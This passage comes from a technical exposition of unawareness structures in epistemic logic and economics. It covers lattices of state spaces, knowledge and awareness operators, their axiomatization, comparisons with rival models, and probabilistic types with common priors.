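In the two-space examples, the state (p) has one possibility set, so a doctor who knows about the fever at (p) knows about it in every situation that (p) represents. If she may or may not have taken the patient's temperature, the model needs a separate state for each case, even though the patient's condition is the same in both, because a state has to record what the agent knows as well as the facts.

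Decision theorists often leave events about agents' minds out of their states. Schipper (2011), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, points out that people usually bet on physical events, so a list of physical events is enough for a theory of choice. But an agent who knows that she knows something knows an event about her own mind, and the states must be able to describe that event.

Heifetz and colleagues give an example with one agent and two facts, p and q. They write jp for "she knows whether p" (she knows p or knows ¬p) and up for "she is unaware of p". In S_p, she can have three attitudes to p, and p is either true or false, so there are six states.

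| State in S_p | Possibility set |
|---|---|
| (jp, p) | {(jp, p)} |
| (jp, ¬p) | {(jp, ¬p)} |
| (¬jp, p) or (¬jp, ¬p) | {(¬jp, p), (¬jp, ¬p)} |
| (up, p) or (up, ¬p) | the blank state in S_∅ |

S_q has six states of the same kind. S_pq has 36 states, one for each pairing of nine combinations of attitudes with four combinations of facts. Counting the six states in S_p and the blank state, Ω has 49. At (up, jq, p, q), for instance, both facts are true, and the agent knows q and is unaware of p. Her possibility set is {(jq, q)}, which lies in S_q.

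The nine combinations leave out some kinds of knowledge, such as knowing that p and q are either both true or both false without knowing which. Including every pattern of this sort would raise the top space from 36 states to 52. An earlier version, *Interactive Unawareness and Speculative Trade* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2003), defined the states as all the complete and consistent descriptions in the language, which would require the 52. The 2004 version drops that definition and presents the 36 states as a simplified structure.

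### Knowledge and awareness as events

The definition of knowledge is the usual one:

K_i(E) = {ω : Π_i(ω) ⊆ E}

If no state qualifies, K_i(E) is the empty event ∅_S(E). K_i(E) must itself be an event with the same base space as E, because otherwise nobody could know or wonder whether i knows E in the ordinary way.

The projection conditions guarantee this. If the agent knows E at ω, her possibility set lies in a space that can express E, so by the preservation of knowledge she also knows E at ω_S(E), the projection of ω to S(E). Conversely, if she knows E at ω_S(E), the preservation of ignorance gives Π_i(ω) ⊆ Π_i(ω_S(E))↑ ⊆ E, so she knows E at ω.

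In the example where ignorance wasn't preserved, the doctor knew about the fever only at (p), and {(p)} is not an event. In the example where knowledge wasn't preserved, she knew about it at (p, r) and (p, ¬r) but not at (p), so "she knows there is a fever" would have the base space S_pr. No one could then think about her knowledge of fevers without the concept of AIDS.

Heifetz and colleagues take over Modica and Rustichini's definition, under which unawareness is the event

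U_i(E) = ¬K_i(E) ∩ ¬K_i¬K_i(E)

Awareness, A_i(E), is the negation of this. All these events have the same base space, so A_i(E) = K_i(E) ∪ K_i¬K_i(E). In the two-fact example, with E as "p is true", counting states gives the following.

| Event | In S_p | In S_pq | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 3 | 18 | 21 |
| She knows E | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| She knows that she doesn't know E | 3 | 18 | 21 |
| She is aware of E | 4 | 24 | 28 |
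| She is unaware of E | 2 | 12 | 14 |

The last two rows add up to 42 of the 49 states. In the other seven, those of S_q and S_∅, she is neither aware nor unaware of E, because their vocabularies can't express a claim about p.

The definition refers to knowledge of E, but awareness turns out to depend only on the vocabulary of E:

A_i(E) = K_i(S(E)↑)

An agent is aware of E exactly when she knows the tautology "E or not E". Awareness implies this knowledge because if she knows E, or knows that she doesn't know E, her possibility set lies inside an event with base space S(E), and so inside S(E)↑.

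For the converse, suppose Π_i(ω) lies inside S(E)↑. If it also lies inside E, she knows E and is aware of it. If it doesn't, she doesn't know E at any state in Π_i(ω), because each has the same possibility set as ω by stationarity. E is expressible at all of those states, so they all belong to ¬K_i(E). So she knows that she doesn't know E, which makes her aware of it.

Schipper starts from the right-hand side and defines awareness of E as having a possibility set inside S(E)↑. The two definitions are equivalent, but his is easier to use because we can tell what an agent is aware of from the space that contains her possibility set.

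Several properties follow almost at once.

- Symmetry: A_i(¬E) = A_i(E), because E and ¬E have the same base space.
- AU introspection: U_i(E) also has the base space S(E), so A_i(U_i(E)) = A_i(E). Negating both sides gives U_i(U_i(E)) = U_i(E), which is stronger than the inclusion that Dekel and colleagues asked for.
- KU introspection: an agent who is unaware of E has a possibility set in a space that can't express E, so she can't know U_i(E). If she is aware of E, then U_i(E) is false, and generalized reflexivity prevents her from knowing anything false.
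- Conjunction: she is aware of "E and F" exactly when she is aware of both, because the base space of the conjunction is the join of theirs.

KU introspection depends on conditions on the agent's knowledge. Schipper reports that he, Oliver Board and Kim-Sau Chung found that it could fail in structures without generalized reflexivity and stationarity.

The conjunction property is the most questionable as a description of how people think. It implies that someone who can think about each fact separately can think about any compound of them, however complicated. Schipper calls the assumption "not completely innocent", since people sometimes have two thoughts and fail to connect them. The model describes agents who lack concepts but otherwise reason perfectly, so it is a poor fit for someone who has every concept she needs but hasn't put them together.

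### Where the impossibility proof stops

The structure satisfies plausibility, KU introspection and AU introspection, and K_i(Ω) = Ω still holds. The line of algebra that ruled out unawareness in a single space starts in the same way here, but it ends somewhere else:

U_i(E) ⊆ U_i(U_i(E)) ⊆ ¬K_i(¬K_i(U_i(E))) = ¬K_i(¬∅_S(E)) = ¬K_i(S(E)↑) = U_i(E)

The argument fails at the step that negates the empty event, because that negation is Ω in a single space but S(E)↑ here. An agent who is unaware of E doesn't know "E or not E", as should be the case, and the chain leads back to U_i(E).

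At (up, jq, p, q) the agent doesn't know "p or not p", but she knows q, "q or not q" and Ω. Monotonicity also holds here, but it doesn't cause the further problem it caused in a single space. The event "q is true" contains states such as (jq, q) that can't express p, so it isn't a subset of "p or not p". Monotonicity therefore doesn't imply that an agent who knows q also knows "p or not p".

The possibility sets alone are not enough to model unawareness. Heifetz and colleagues consider flattening the model by putting all the states into one space and keeping the possibility sets. Negation then becomes the ordinary complement, so at (up, jq, p, q) the agent would know that p is false even though p is true. The flattened model has deluded agents instead of unaware ones, and the impossibility theorem applies to it.

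### Several agents

With several agents, each has her own possibility correspondence on the same lattice. Since A_j(E) has the base space S(E), and awareness depends only on the base space,

A_i(A_j(E)) = A_i(E)

Anyone who is aware of E can also conceive of someone else being aware of it. In *A Canonical Model for Interactive Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2006) conclude that if everyone is aware of E, there is common awareness of E. The event "everyone is aware of E" has the same base space as E, S(E), so everyone who is aware of E is also aware of that event, and so on for every higher level. Knowledge doesn't work this way, because everyone can know E without E being common knowledge. In Aumann's example, one missing level of knowledge was enough to allow a disagreement.

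"Aware that" can mislead, because in this usage it doesn't imply knowledge. Suppose a specialist is discussing a patient with a family doctor and doesn't know whether the doctor has heard of AIDS. S_r needs four states, (r, +), (r, −), (¬r, +) and (¬r, −), where + means that the doctor has heard of it. The specialist knows the diagnosis, so at (r, +) her possibility set is {(r, +), (r, −)}. The doctor's possibility set is {(r, +), (¬r, +)} at the + states and contains only the blank state at the − states. At (r, +) both are aware of AIDS, so they have common awareness of it, but the specialist doesn't know that the doctor is aware of it.

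An earlier model with several agents, Jing Li's 2003 extension, could not represent this small case. As Heifetz and colleagues describe it, an agent in that model who is certain of the answer to every basic question she is aware of must also know which basic issues everyone else is aware of. The specialist, being certain of the diagnosis, would therefore have to know what the doctor had heard of.

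Now suppose that the specialist is certain that the doctor lacks the concept, and that neither of them has heard of HIV. Let v be "the patient carries HIV". Three spaces are enough, listed here from highest to lowest: S_rv with four states, S_r with two, and S_∅ with one.

The specialist's possibility set is {(r), (¬r)} at all six states of S_rv and S_r. At the blank state, it contains only the blank state. The doctor's possibility set contains only the blank state at every state. The event "the doctor is unaware of AIDS" therefore contains all six states of S_rv and S_r. At each of these six states, the specialist's possibility set lies inside this event, so she knows that he is unaware of AIDS.

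Without S_∅, only an objective space S_rv and a subjective space S_r remain. The doctor's possibility set at (r) must then lie in S_r by confinedness, since no poorer space exists. He is therefore aware of AIDS in every state the specialist considers possible, and she is certain that he is aware of it. The model needs one space for the full description, another for the specialist's picture of the situation, and a third for the picture she attributes to him. If she were aware of everything in the model, the top space could serve for both the full description and her own picture.

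Schipper makes the same objection to adding more agents to Modica and Rustichini's model. At a subjective state, every agent's possibility set would have to stay in that state's space, so each agent would have to assume that the others have the same concepts she does.

Agents need to represent how other people see the world, which also explains four odd states in the example with p and q. With one agent, the two up states in S_p and the two uq states in S_q belong to no possibility set, and Modica and Rustichini's model leaves them out. A second agent who is aware only of p needs the up states to imagine someone who is unaware of p.

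### Checking a proposed structure

A modeler can audit a finite structure in this order.

1. Check that the spaces are disjoint and form a lattice, and that the projections are surjective and commute.
2. Look for two situations with the same facts in which some agent knows or is aware of different things. They need separate states.
3. For each agent and each top state, check that the possibility set is nonempty and lies in one space.
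4. Project the top state into that space. If its image is missing from the possibility set, the agent is certain of something false.
5. Derive the possibility sets in the poorer spaces by projecting to the meet. If two top states share an image, they must give it the same possibility set.
6. Check that every state in a possibility set has that same possibility set.
7. Pick an event E and compute K_i(E). Its states should be exactly those whose projections into S(E) belong to K_i(E). Take negations inside the base space, never in Ω.
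8. Compute A_i(E) from its definition and again as K_i(S(E)↑), and compare the two.
9. For each pair of agents, go to the states that one considers possible and see where the other's possibility set lies. If no poorer space is available there, the model has assumed that the first agent credits the second with all her own concepts.

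## Checking the ordering against a language, and choosing between models

The order on the spaces is abstract, and "richer vocabulary" is only the modeler's interpretation of it. The formal conditions don't guarantee that a richer space contains any new distinctions. The projection from a richer space to a poorer one can be one-to-one, in which case an agent in the richer space has an extra concept that doesn't distinguish any situations the poorer space treats as the same.

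A modeler can start with any lattice and define the vocabulary of S as the set of events whose base space is S or a poorer space. Then S' ⪰ S exactly when the vocabulary of S' includes the vocabulary of S. Since this is always possible, it is no evidence that the projections and the six conditions on possibility sets suit people who lack words. A more demanding test is to start with a language and check whether the whole structure follows from it. Aumann did this for partitions in 1999, and Heifetz and colleagues did it for unawareness in *A Canonical Model for Interactive Unawareness* (2008).

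### Building states out of sentences

1. Choose the atoms, which are the basic facts. Here p is "the patient has a fever" and r is "the patient has AIDS". The language also has a sentence ⊤ that is always true and contains no atoms.
2. Build longer sentences with "not", "and" and k_i, which means "i knows that". Modica and Rustichini's definition of awareness becomes an abbreviation: a_iφ stands for k_iφ ∨ k_i¬k_iφ, and u_iφ for its negation.
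3. For each set α of atoms, collect the sentences that use no other atoms. This is the sub-language L_α.
4. Let the states of the space S_α be the maximally consistent sets of sentences in L_α. Such a set entails no contradiction and, for every sentence in L_α, contains either that sentence or its negation.
5. Project a state to a poorer space by keeping the sentences of the smaller sub-language and deleting the others.
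6. Put ω' in Π_i(ω) if every sentence that i knows at ω belongs to ω', and ω' settles exactly the sentences that i is aware of at ω.

These projections only delete sentences, so they commute. They are surjective because any maximally consistent set in the smaller sub-language extends to one in the larger, and deleting the added sentences gives back the original. Heifetz and colleagues also prove that adding atoms never makes a consistent set of sentences inconsistent, so it makes no difference which sub-language a proof uses.

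One state in S_pr contains p, r, k_d p and u_d r, where d is the 1940s doctor. In that state, the only atom he is aware of is p, so his possibility set lies in S_p. Projecting the state to S_p keeps p and k_d p but deletes r and u_d r, because both contain the atom r. The doctor's picture of the situation therefore omits both AIDS and his unawareness of it.

### The axioms and what they prove

Which sets of sentences are consistent depends on the axioms and rules of inference. Heifetz and colleagues use these:

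- Propositional logic: every tautology is an axiom, and from φ and φ → ψ one may infer ψ.
- Truth: k_iφ → φ.
- Positive introspection: k_iφ → k_i k_iφ.
- Awareness: a_iφ ↔ a_i¬φ, a_i(φ ∧ ψ) ↔ (a_iφ ∧ a_iψ), and a_iφ ↔ a_i k_jφ for every agent j.
- Closure: if φ_1 ∧ … ∧ φ_n → φ is a theorem, and every atom in φ occurs in at least one of φ_1, …, φ_n, then k_iφ_1 ∧ … ∧ k_iφ_n → k_iφ is a theorem too.

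The condition on atoms in the closure rule allows for unawareness. "If p, then p or r" is a tautology, so without the condition a doctor who knew about the fever would also know "fever or AIDS". The condition blocks this inference because r does not occur in p.

The list leaves out negative introspection, ¬k_iφ → k_i¬k_iφ, which would make everyone aware of everything. The principle still holds for any φ that an agent is aware of, because she either knows φ or knows that she doesn't.

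She also knows every theorem that she is aware of. If φ is a theorem, so is a_iφ → φ, and the closure rule turns this into k_i a_iφ → k_iφ. Positive introspection and closure give a_iφ → k_i a_iφ, and these two implications together give a_iφ → k_iφ.

The axioms, as stated in the 2005 working paper, cannot prove k_i⊤, although it is true at every state of every unawareness structure. This is because if every sentence of the form k_iφ is read as false, all the axioms come out true and the rules still lead only from truths to truths, but k_i⊤ is false. Adding k_i⊤ as an axiom, as in Modica and Rustichini's 1999 system, repairs the gap.

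With that addition, the test succeeds. The possibility sets from step 6 satisfy all six conditions. For example, the truth axiom gives generalized reflexivity, and positive introspection and the awareness axioms give stationarity. The states that contain k_iφ are also exactly the states in K_i(E), where E is the event that φ is true. The base space of E is the space whose atoms are those in φ, so "the poorest space that can express E" now has a literal meaning.

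The main result, completeness, is that a sentence follows from the axioms if and only if it is true in every unawareness structure, at every state whose vocabulary can express it. A language that also has sentences such as "there is something I am unaware of" needs additional structure. In *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (2009), each state of the canonical model must explicitly specify its own language.

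Even with the theorem, some lattices still need justification. The axioms permit the earlier lattice in which nobody can think "fever and weight loss" without the concept of AIDS, but the modeler still has to explain why anyone with the first two concepts must also have the third. Modelers can find such cases quickly by writing down the atoms and the base space of each atom.

### True, false and undefined

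The sentence r is neither true nor false in a state of S_p. Halpern and Rêgo, in *Interactive Unawareness Revisited* (2008), treat "undefined" as a third truth value, which gives two notions of validity. A sentence is weakly valid if it is never false and strongly valid if it is always true. "r or not r" is weakly valid but not strongly valid, because it is undefined throughout S_p. The axioms above capture weak validity.

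In the original language, strong validity is almost useless, because every sentence that contains an atom is undefined in some state. Halpern and Rêgo therefore add a second implication, ↪, under which p ↪ p is true even where p is undefined. With it they can write "φ is undefined" as a sentence and state confinedness as two axioms. The first is that anything undefined at a state is undefined at every state the agent considers possible there. The second is that a sentence defined at one of the states she considers possible is defined at all of them.

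Adding the axiom that no sentence is undefined turns this second system into the ordinary logic of partitions. In this sense, an unawareness structure differs from a standard model of knowledge only in having a third truth value.

The extended language suits the modeler better than the agents. When the doctor is unaware of AIDS, r has a truth value at the true state but is undefined at every state he considers possible. So the sentence "the doctor knows that r is undefined" is true, even though r is defined at the true state and the doctor cannot think about r.

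### Other ways to read the order

A poorer space could also represent what a person fails to perceive. Belardinelli and Schipper open their paper with an invented dinner conversation in which an economist calls unawareness "bounded perception" instead of bounded rationality, because the agents reason perfectly about whatever they are aware of. This reading suits a person who never notices that some feature of the world exists. But a colour-blind person who can't see whether a light is red or green can still think about the difference and about other people who see it. A larger possibility set in the same space describes her better than a poorer space.

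Unawareness structures are a worse fit for limits on time or computing power. The awareness axioms imply that an agent is aware of a sentence exactly when she is aware of every atom in it, however long the sentence is. The closure rule then implies that she knows every consequence of her knowledge that her vocabulary can express. No space in the lattice describes someone who has the full vocabulary but lacks the time to work out those consequences.

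### Awareness as a list of sentences

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern's 1988 model can describe that person. It has one state space, and at each state an agent has a set of states she considers possible and a list of sentences she is aware of. She implicitly knows φ if φ is true in all the states she considers possible. She explicitly knows φ if she implicitly knows it and it is on her list.

The list can contain any sentences, such as those whose truth the agent could work out in an hour. Two sentences that are true in the same states can therefore differ in whether she is aware of them. This violates event sufficiency, one of the two assumptions to which Dekel and colleagues traced their impossibility theorem. The drawback is that a modeler has to write down a formal language before describing anyone's awareness, and economists usually describe games and contracts without one.

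Halpern and Rêgo proved that Fagin and Halpern's model and the lattice can be translated into each other if the lists meet two conditions. A sentence must be on the list exactly when all its atoms are, and the list must be the same at every state the agent considers possible. Knowledge in the lattice then corresponds to explicit knowledge in Fagin and Halpern's model, and a sentence about knowledge and awareness has the same truth value in both models wherever it has one in the lattice.

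The conversion from lists to a lattice copies every state once for each vocabulary. Three atoms give eight vocabularies, so eight states become 64. The three-fact example in the section on building the spaces had only 27 states, because erasing r in that example merges (p, q, r) and (p, q, ¬r) into one state. Copying keeps them separate, which is harmless but wasteful.

Three other models turn out to be close relatives.

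- Modica and Rustichini (1999) take as basic a set of objective states, a collection of subjective ones and a map from each objective state to the agent's picture of it. Halpern proved in 2001 that this is equivalent to the restricted list model with one agent. Heifetz and colleagues describe their own axioms as equivalent to a version of Modica and Rustichini's for several agents.
- Li (2009) starts with yes-or-no questions. A full state answers all of them, and the agent's own space is the product of the possible answers to the questions she is aware of. This model also has one agent. Sander Heinsalu proved in 2012 that it is equivalent to the logic of awareness.
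- Gaia Belardinelli and Rasmus Rendsvig (2022) take a Kripke model, which is a set of states with arrows to the states an agent can't rule out, and copy it for each set of atoms. The arrows represent uncertainty, and a separate map to a copy with fewer atoms represents unawareness. As Belardinelli and Schipper report, this work, like Halpern and Rêgo's, established an equivalence with Fagin and Halpern's model for explicit knowledge and awareness.

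The agreement among so many separately built models is some evidence that they describe a single notion. But they agree only under the same two restrictions on awareness, so the evidence doesn't extend to other kinds of unawareness, such as being unable to process a long sentence.

### Adding implicit knowledge to the lattice

Until recently the lattice had no counterpart of implicit knowledge. Belardinelli and Schipper added one by giving each agent a second, implicit possibility set, Λ_i(ω), which lies in the same space as ω. These sets partition each space, as in Aumann's model. Projecting Λ_i(ω) into the agent's own space gives her ordinary possibility set Π_i(ω), and the implicit set at a projected state is the projection of the implicit set at the original state. An agent then knows an event explicitly if and only if she knows it implicitly and is aware of it.

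Suppose the doctor knows whether the patient has a fever and is unaware of AIDS, so that at (p, r) his ordinary possibility set is {(p)}. His implicit set Λ could then be either {(p, r), (p, ¬r)}, in which case he has no information about AIDS, or {(p, r)}, in which case he has the information but lacks the concept. In the second case he might, for example, have noticed every sign of the disease and would recognise it as soon as someone explained what it was.

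He can't have the information only for patients without a fever. If he did, Λ would group (p, r) with (p, ¬r) but separate (¬p, r) from (¬p, ¬r). Projecting the implicit set at (p, r) into S_r gives {(r), (¬r)}, while projecting the one at (¬p, r) gives {(r)}. But both states project to (r), which can have only one implicit set. As with explicit knowledge, splitting (r) into two states that record which kind of information he has would avoid the clash.

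Implicit knowledge is hard to observe. The economist at the invented dinner objects that any test would make the person aware of the event, and so would test explicit knowledge instead. Becoming aware might also change what the person knows. An agent who is unaware of an event always implicitly knows that she is unaware of it, although KU introspection prevents her from knowing this explicitly. So it seems best to treat Λ as the modeler's record of what information has reached the agent, not as something she could consult.

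Its main benefit is a closer match with Fagin and Halpern's model. To turn a lattice into that model, Belardinelli and Schipper keep only the top space, use Λ as the partition, and let each agent's list contain every sentence expressible in the space of her ordinary possibility set. To go the other way, they build a version of Fagin and Halpern's model for each sub-language and link the versions with projections. The two models then match on implicit knowledge as well as on explicit knowledge and awareness, and one set of axioms is sound and complete for both.

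### Could a single state space be enough?

Fritz and Lederman think the move to many spaces was premature. They object that the impossibility theorem's conditions need to hold only at states representing real situations, and they give a four-state model. In this model, negation is the ordinary set complement. Awareness is represented by a second partition, which can change from state to state, and the agent is aware of an event if the event is a union of that partition's cells.

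| State | States she considers possible | Cells of her awareness partition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | {1}, {2, 3, 4} |
| 2 | 2 | {1}, {2}, {3, 4} |
| 3 | 3 | {1}, {3}, {2, 4} |
| 4 | 4 | {1}, {4}, {2, 3} |

Only state 1 represents a real situation. There she is unaware of {3} because it contains part, but not all, of the cell {2, 3, 4}. The same is true of {1, 2, 4}, the event that she is unaware of {3}, so she is also unaware of being unaware. Plausibility, KU introspection and AU introspection all hold at state 1. They don't all hold at state 2, where she knows {1, 2, 4} and therefore knows that she is unaware of {3}.

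Fritz and Lederman argue that any standard model with unawareness must contain such states, even though they look like a defect. By AU introspection, an agent who is unaware of E is unaware of being unaware of it. By plausibility, she then doesn't know that she doesn't know that she is unaware of E. In a standard model, an agent who doesn't know something considers at least one state possible where it is false. So she considers a state possible where she knows that she is unaware of E. In their view, such states only help to specify what she knows at the real state, and need no interpretation of their own.

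They also prove a new impossibility result, which applies even if its assumptions hold at only one real state. Assume that anyone aware of ¬E is aware of E, and that anyone aware of "E and F" is aware of both. In a single state space, E is the same event as E ∩ Ω, so an agent who is aware of E is aware of Ω. Since Ω is the negation of the empty event, she is also aware of the empty event. The empty event is the same as ∅ ∩ F for any F, so she is aware of every event.

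Fritz and Lederman respond by giving up the assumption about conjunctions. Inspector Gregory, from the Sherlock Holmes story, is attending to whether the dog barked but not to whether Holmes is smoking a pipe. "The dog barked" is logically equivalent to "the dog barked, and if Holmes is smoking, the dog barked". If equivalent sentences describe the same event, Gregory is attending to this conjunction without attending to its second half.

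The best reply is that equivalent sentences need not describe the same event. In *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, Wesley Holliday suggests reading an event in the lattice as the conditions under which it is true, paired with a subject matter. "The dog barked" and the longer sentence have the same truth conditions, but only the longer one is about Holmes's smoking.

On this reading, the impossibility proof fails at its last step. The negation of Ω is the empty event of the poorest space, ∅_S_∅. Its conjunction with F is the empty event of F's own base space, which is a different event whenever expressing F requires some vocabulary. Being aware of the first doesn't imply being aware of the second, so both assumptions can hold in the lattice.

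Fritz and Lederman's case is strongest when unawareness is understood as inattention. Most people know there are more than four stars, but few were attending to this before they read this sentence. In their model, an agent can know something without being aware of it, whereas knowledge in the original lattice requires awareness. Their logic is also decidable, meaning that a mechanical procedure can determine whether any sentence is valid.

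Their approach seems less suited to missing vocabulary. "The patient has AIDS or she does not" is the same event as Ω, and every agent is aware of Ω. They can answer that the doctor has this event in mind under another description, such as "she has a fever or she does not". That is consistent, but the model then cannot represent which description he has in mind, and that can matter in a contract or a conversation.

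### Partial states and overconfident agents

In Holliday's model, each state is a partial description that other states may refine with more detail, and the awareness correspondence gives the descriptions an agent is aware of. She is aware of an event E if she can apply the distinction between E and ¬E to each of these descriptions. This means that whenever a description leaves E open, she must also be aware of its least detailed refinement that makes E true and its least detailed refinement that makes E false.

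One reason to treat awareness as basic is that defining it through knowledge can give the wrong result when someone has a false belief. Suppose an investor believes he knows a firm is profitable, when in fact it is hiding losses. He doesn't know that the firm is profitable, because it isn't. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know, because he thinks he does. Modica and Rustichini's definition therefore counts him as unaware of the firm's profitability, even though he has a definite opinion about it.

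The objection is more a problem for the definition of awareness than for the lattice. The case can't arise in the original lattice because generalized reflexivity rules out false certainty. A modeler who wants to include mistaken agents can drop that condition and use Schipper's definition. Under it, an agent is aware of whatever the space containing her possibility set can express, so the investor counts as aware.

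Holliday also rejects the principle that anyone aware of a conjunction is aware of each part. Someone can be aware of the event that two players will play a Nash equilibrium without having the more general concept of a correlated equilibrium, which covers every Nash equilibrium. He requires only that an agent is aware of E if she is aware of ¬E, that she is aware of the always-true event, and that she is aware of the conjunction of any two events she is aware of. His main theorem is that partial states can represent any Boolean algebra of events with such an awareness operator and with knowledge and belief operators that satisfy some minimal axioms.

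Fritz and Lederman's models satisfy the same three requirements but are less general. The events an agent is aware of must be unions of smallest cells, so the models can't describe someone who can keep dividing every possibility indefinitely. Neither approach is equivalent to the lattice, which satisfies the principle about conjunctions that fails in both approaches.

These models also avoid the impossibility result of Dekel and colleagues in different ways. The lattice changes what negation means, and Holliday weakens the plausibility axiom. Another option is to give up AU introspection, which fails in the example of Watson and the silent dog. The economist Satoshi Fukuda studied unawareness without this axiom in 2021.

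### Choosing a model

- For several people who lack concepts and reason about one another, as in the agreement theorem, use the lattice. Each agent's own model of the situation is the part of the lattice at or below her space, and the modeler doesn't have to write down a formal language.
- For limits on time or memory, use Fagin and Halpern's lists, without the two restrictions that make them equivalent to the lattice.
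- For one agent who lacks concepts, Modica and Rustichini's or Li's model is simpler.
- To change someone's awareness while holding her information fixed, use Belardinelli and Rendsvig's lattice of Kripke models or the version with implicit knowledge.
- For a person who has every concept but is not attending to some of them, Fritz and Lederman's partitions are enough.
- For overconfident agents, or for work that depends on a Boolean algebra of events, use Holliday's partial states.

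## Adding probabilities and a common prior

A possibility set contains the states an agent can't rule out, but Aumann's theorem is about how likely she thinks those states are. *Unawareness, beliefs, and speculative trade* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2013) therefore replaces each possibility set with a type. Agent i's type at a state ω, written t_i(ω), is a probability distribution over the states of one space in the lattice.

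The idea of a type comes from John Harsanyi's work on games in the 1960s. Because states also record what the agents think, a distribution over states is a belief about other people's types, and therefore about their beliefs and awareness. So one distribution can represent what the specialist thinks about the patient, what she thinks the doctor thinks, what she thinks he thinks she thinks, and so on without end. Each step may use a poorer vocabulary than the one before. Schipper reports that he, Heifetz and Meier built a structure in 2012 that contains every such hierarchy of beliefs.

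### Conditions on types

A distribution μ on a rich space determines a distribution on every poorer space S, called the marginal of μ on S and written μ|_S. The marginal gives each state in S the total probability of the richer states that project to it. Let Δ(S) be the set of all distributions on S. Types must meet four conditions.

1. Confinement: if ω lies in S', then t_i(ω) is in Δ(L) for some space L with S' ⪰ L. An agent's beliefs use a single vocabulary, no richer than that of the state.
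2. Projections Preserve Posteriors: if t_i(ω) is in Δ(L) and L ⪰ S, then t_i(ω_S) = t_i(ω)|_S. Removing words from the description of a state doesn't change the probability of anything the remaining words can express.
3. Projections add no awareness: if t_i(ω_S) is in Δ(T), then t_i(ω) lies on a space at least as expressive as T.
4. Introspection: an agent is certain of her own type. Let Ben_i(ω) be the set of states where her type, or its marginal on the space of t_i(ω), equals t_i(ω). If an event E contains Ben_i(ω), then t_i(ω) gives E probability 1.

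In an infinite space, some sets may have no probability, so the definitions apply only to events that do have one, which are called measurable. In a finite structure, we can let every event be measurable.

The first three conditions imply the same rule for projections that held for possibility sets. Let L be the space of t_i(ω), and let M be the meet of L and S. Then

t_i(ω_S) = t_i(ω)|_M.

The proof follows the earlier one. The three conditions together imply that t_i(ω_S) is a probability measure on M, and by condition 2 it equals t_i(ω_M), the marginal of t_i(ω) on M.

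For example, suppose the specialist is aware of fever (p) and AIDS (r) but not of weight loss (q). At every state in S_pqr, her type gives these probabilities:

| | AIDS | No AIDS |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| No fever | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Her type is the same at every state in S_pr, because the projection removes only a word she wasn't using. In S_pq, the only word she can still use is "fever", so her type lies on S_p and assigns probability 0.8 to fever. In S_r, her type assigns probability 0.4 to AIDS.

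Condition 2 rules out the looser connection in Galanis's *Unawareness of Theorems*, where an agent's unawareness can limit her knowledge of events she is aware of.

None of the four conditions corresponds to generalized reflexivity, so an agent can be certain of something false. *Unawareness, Beliefs and Games* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2007) gives an example with two mathematicians, Emmy and Nicolai. States a and b lie in a space that can describe a particular brilliant idea, and c is the only state in a poorer space that can't.

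| True state | Emmy is certain of | Nicolai is certain of |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | a |
| b | b | c |
| c | c | c |

At state a, both mathematicians are aware of the idea, but Emmy is certain that the state is b, where Nicolai is unaware of it. These types satisfy all four conditions even though Emmy is wrong about Nicolai's awareness.

### Awareness, belief and common certainty

The expression t_i(ω)(E) means the probability that t_i(ω) gives to the part of E lying in its own space. If that space can't express E, the expression has no value. Awareness of E and belief in E with probability at least p are then the events

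A_i(E) = {ω : t_i(ω) lies on a space at least as expressive as S(E)}

B_i^p(E) = {ω : t_i(ω)(E) ≥ p}

If no state qualifies, each is the empty event ∅_S(E). Certainty is the case p = 1. Let B^1(E) be the event that every agent is certain of E, the intersection of B_i^1(E) over all agents. Common certainty is then

CB^1(E) = B^1(E) ∩ B^1(B^1(E)) ∩ B^1(B^1(B^1(E))) ∩ …

All of these events have the same base space as E. Suppose agent i is aware of E at ω. By condition 2, her type at ω_S(E), the projection of ω to the base space of E, is the marginal of her type at ω. A marginal preserves the probability of every event that the poorer space can express, so

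t_i(ω)(E) = t_i(ω_S(E))(E).

Conversely, if she is aware of E at the projection, she is also aware of E at ω by condition 3, and the same equation follows. The projection alone therefore determines whether she is aware of E and what probability she gives it. For example, the specialist assigns probability 0.8 to fever at both (p, q, r) and (p).

This makes A_i(E) and B_i^p(E) events with base space S(E). The event that agent i gives E probability exactly q also has that base space, because it is the intersection of B_i^q(E) and B_i^(1−q)(¬E). Intersections of events with the same base space keep that base space, so common certainty of E is an event with base space S(E) too. Proofs about agreement depend on this because they have to move a probability from one space to another without changing it.

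Every probability is at least zero, so B_i^0(E) = A_i(E). An agent is aware of an event exactly when she assigns it a probability, even if it is zero.

Negated beliefs need more care here than in a single state space. If p is 1/2, the event ¬B_i^p(E) contains the states where agent i is aware of E but gives it probability less than 1/2. It also contains the states that can express E but where she is unaware of it. The 1940s doctor is unaware of AIDS, so he does not think it at least 50% likely, but we can't infer that he thinks its absence more than 50% likely.

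An event Z is self-evident if Z ⊆ B_i^1(Z) for every agent i. Meier and Schipper (2014), in *Speculative Trade under Unawareness*, carry over the usual test from single-space models: F is common certainty at ω exactly when some self-evident event contains ω and lies inside B_i^1(F) for every agent i, which means everyone is certain of F throughout that event. Common certainty of F guarantees that everyone is aware of F, because an agent can't be certain of an event she can't express. Unlike common knowledge, it doesn't guarantee that F is true.

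### A prior as an average of types

In a single state space, a prior for agent i is a distribution that equals its own weighted average of her types:

P(E) = Σ P(s) · t_i(s)(E), summing over all states s.

In the four-state example from the first section, agent 1's posteriors for the event {1} were 1/2 and 0, which average to its prior probability of 1/4.

With unawareness, a prior is a family of distributions P_i^S, one for each space S. Heifetz and colleagues require the family to meet two conditions.

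- It is projective: if S' ⪰ S, then P_i^S is the marginal of P_i^S'.
- It averages the agent's types: for every space S and every event E that S can express,

P_i^S(E ∩ S ∩ A_i(E)) = Σ P_i^S(s) · t_i(s)(E), summing over the states s in S ∩ A_i(E).

The sum covers only the states where she is aware of E because t_i(s)(E) has no value anywhere else. Treating the missing values as zeros would give wrong answers. Suppose she is aware of AIDS only in states of S with total prior probability 1/2. "AIDS or no AIDS" is true throughout S, so its prior probability is 1, but the average would be 1/2. Restricting the event on the left side to the states where she is aware of it makes both sides 1/2.

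A common prior is a single family that is a prior for every agent. A modeler only needs to check the averaging equation on the top space because, as Meier and Schipper note, the marginals of a prior on the top space give a prior on the whole lattice.

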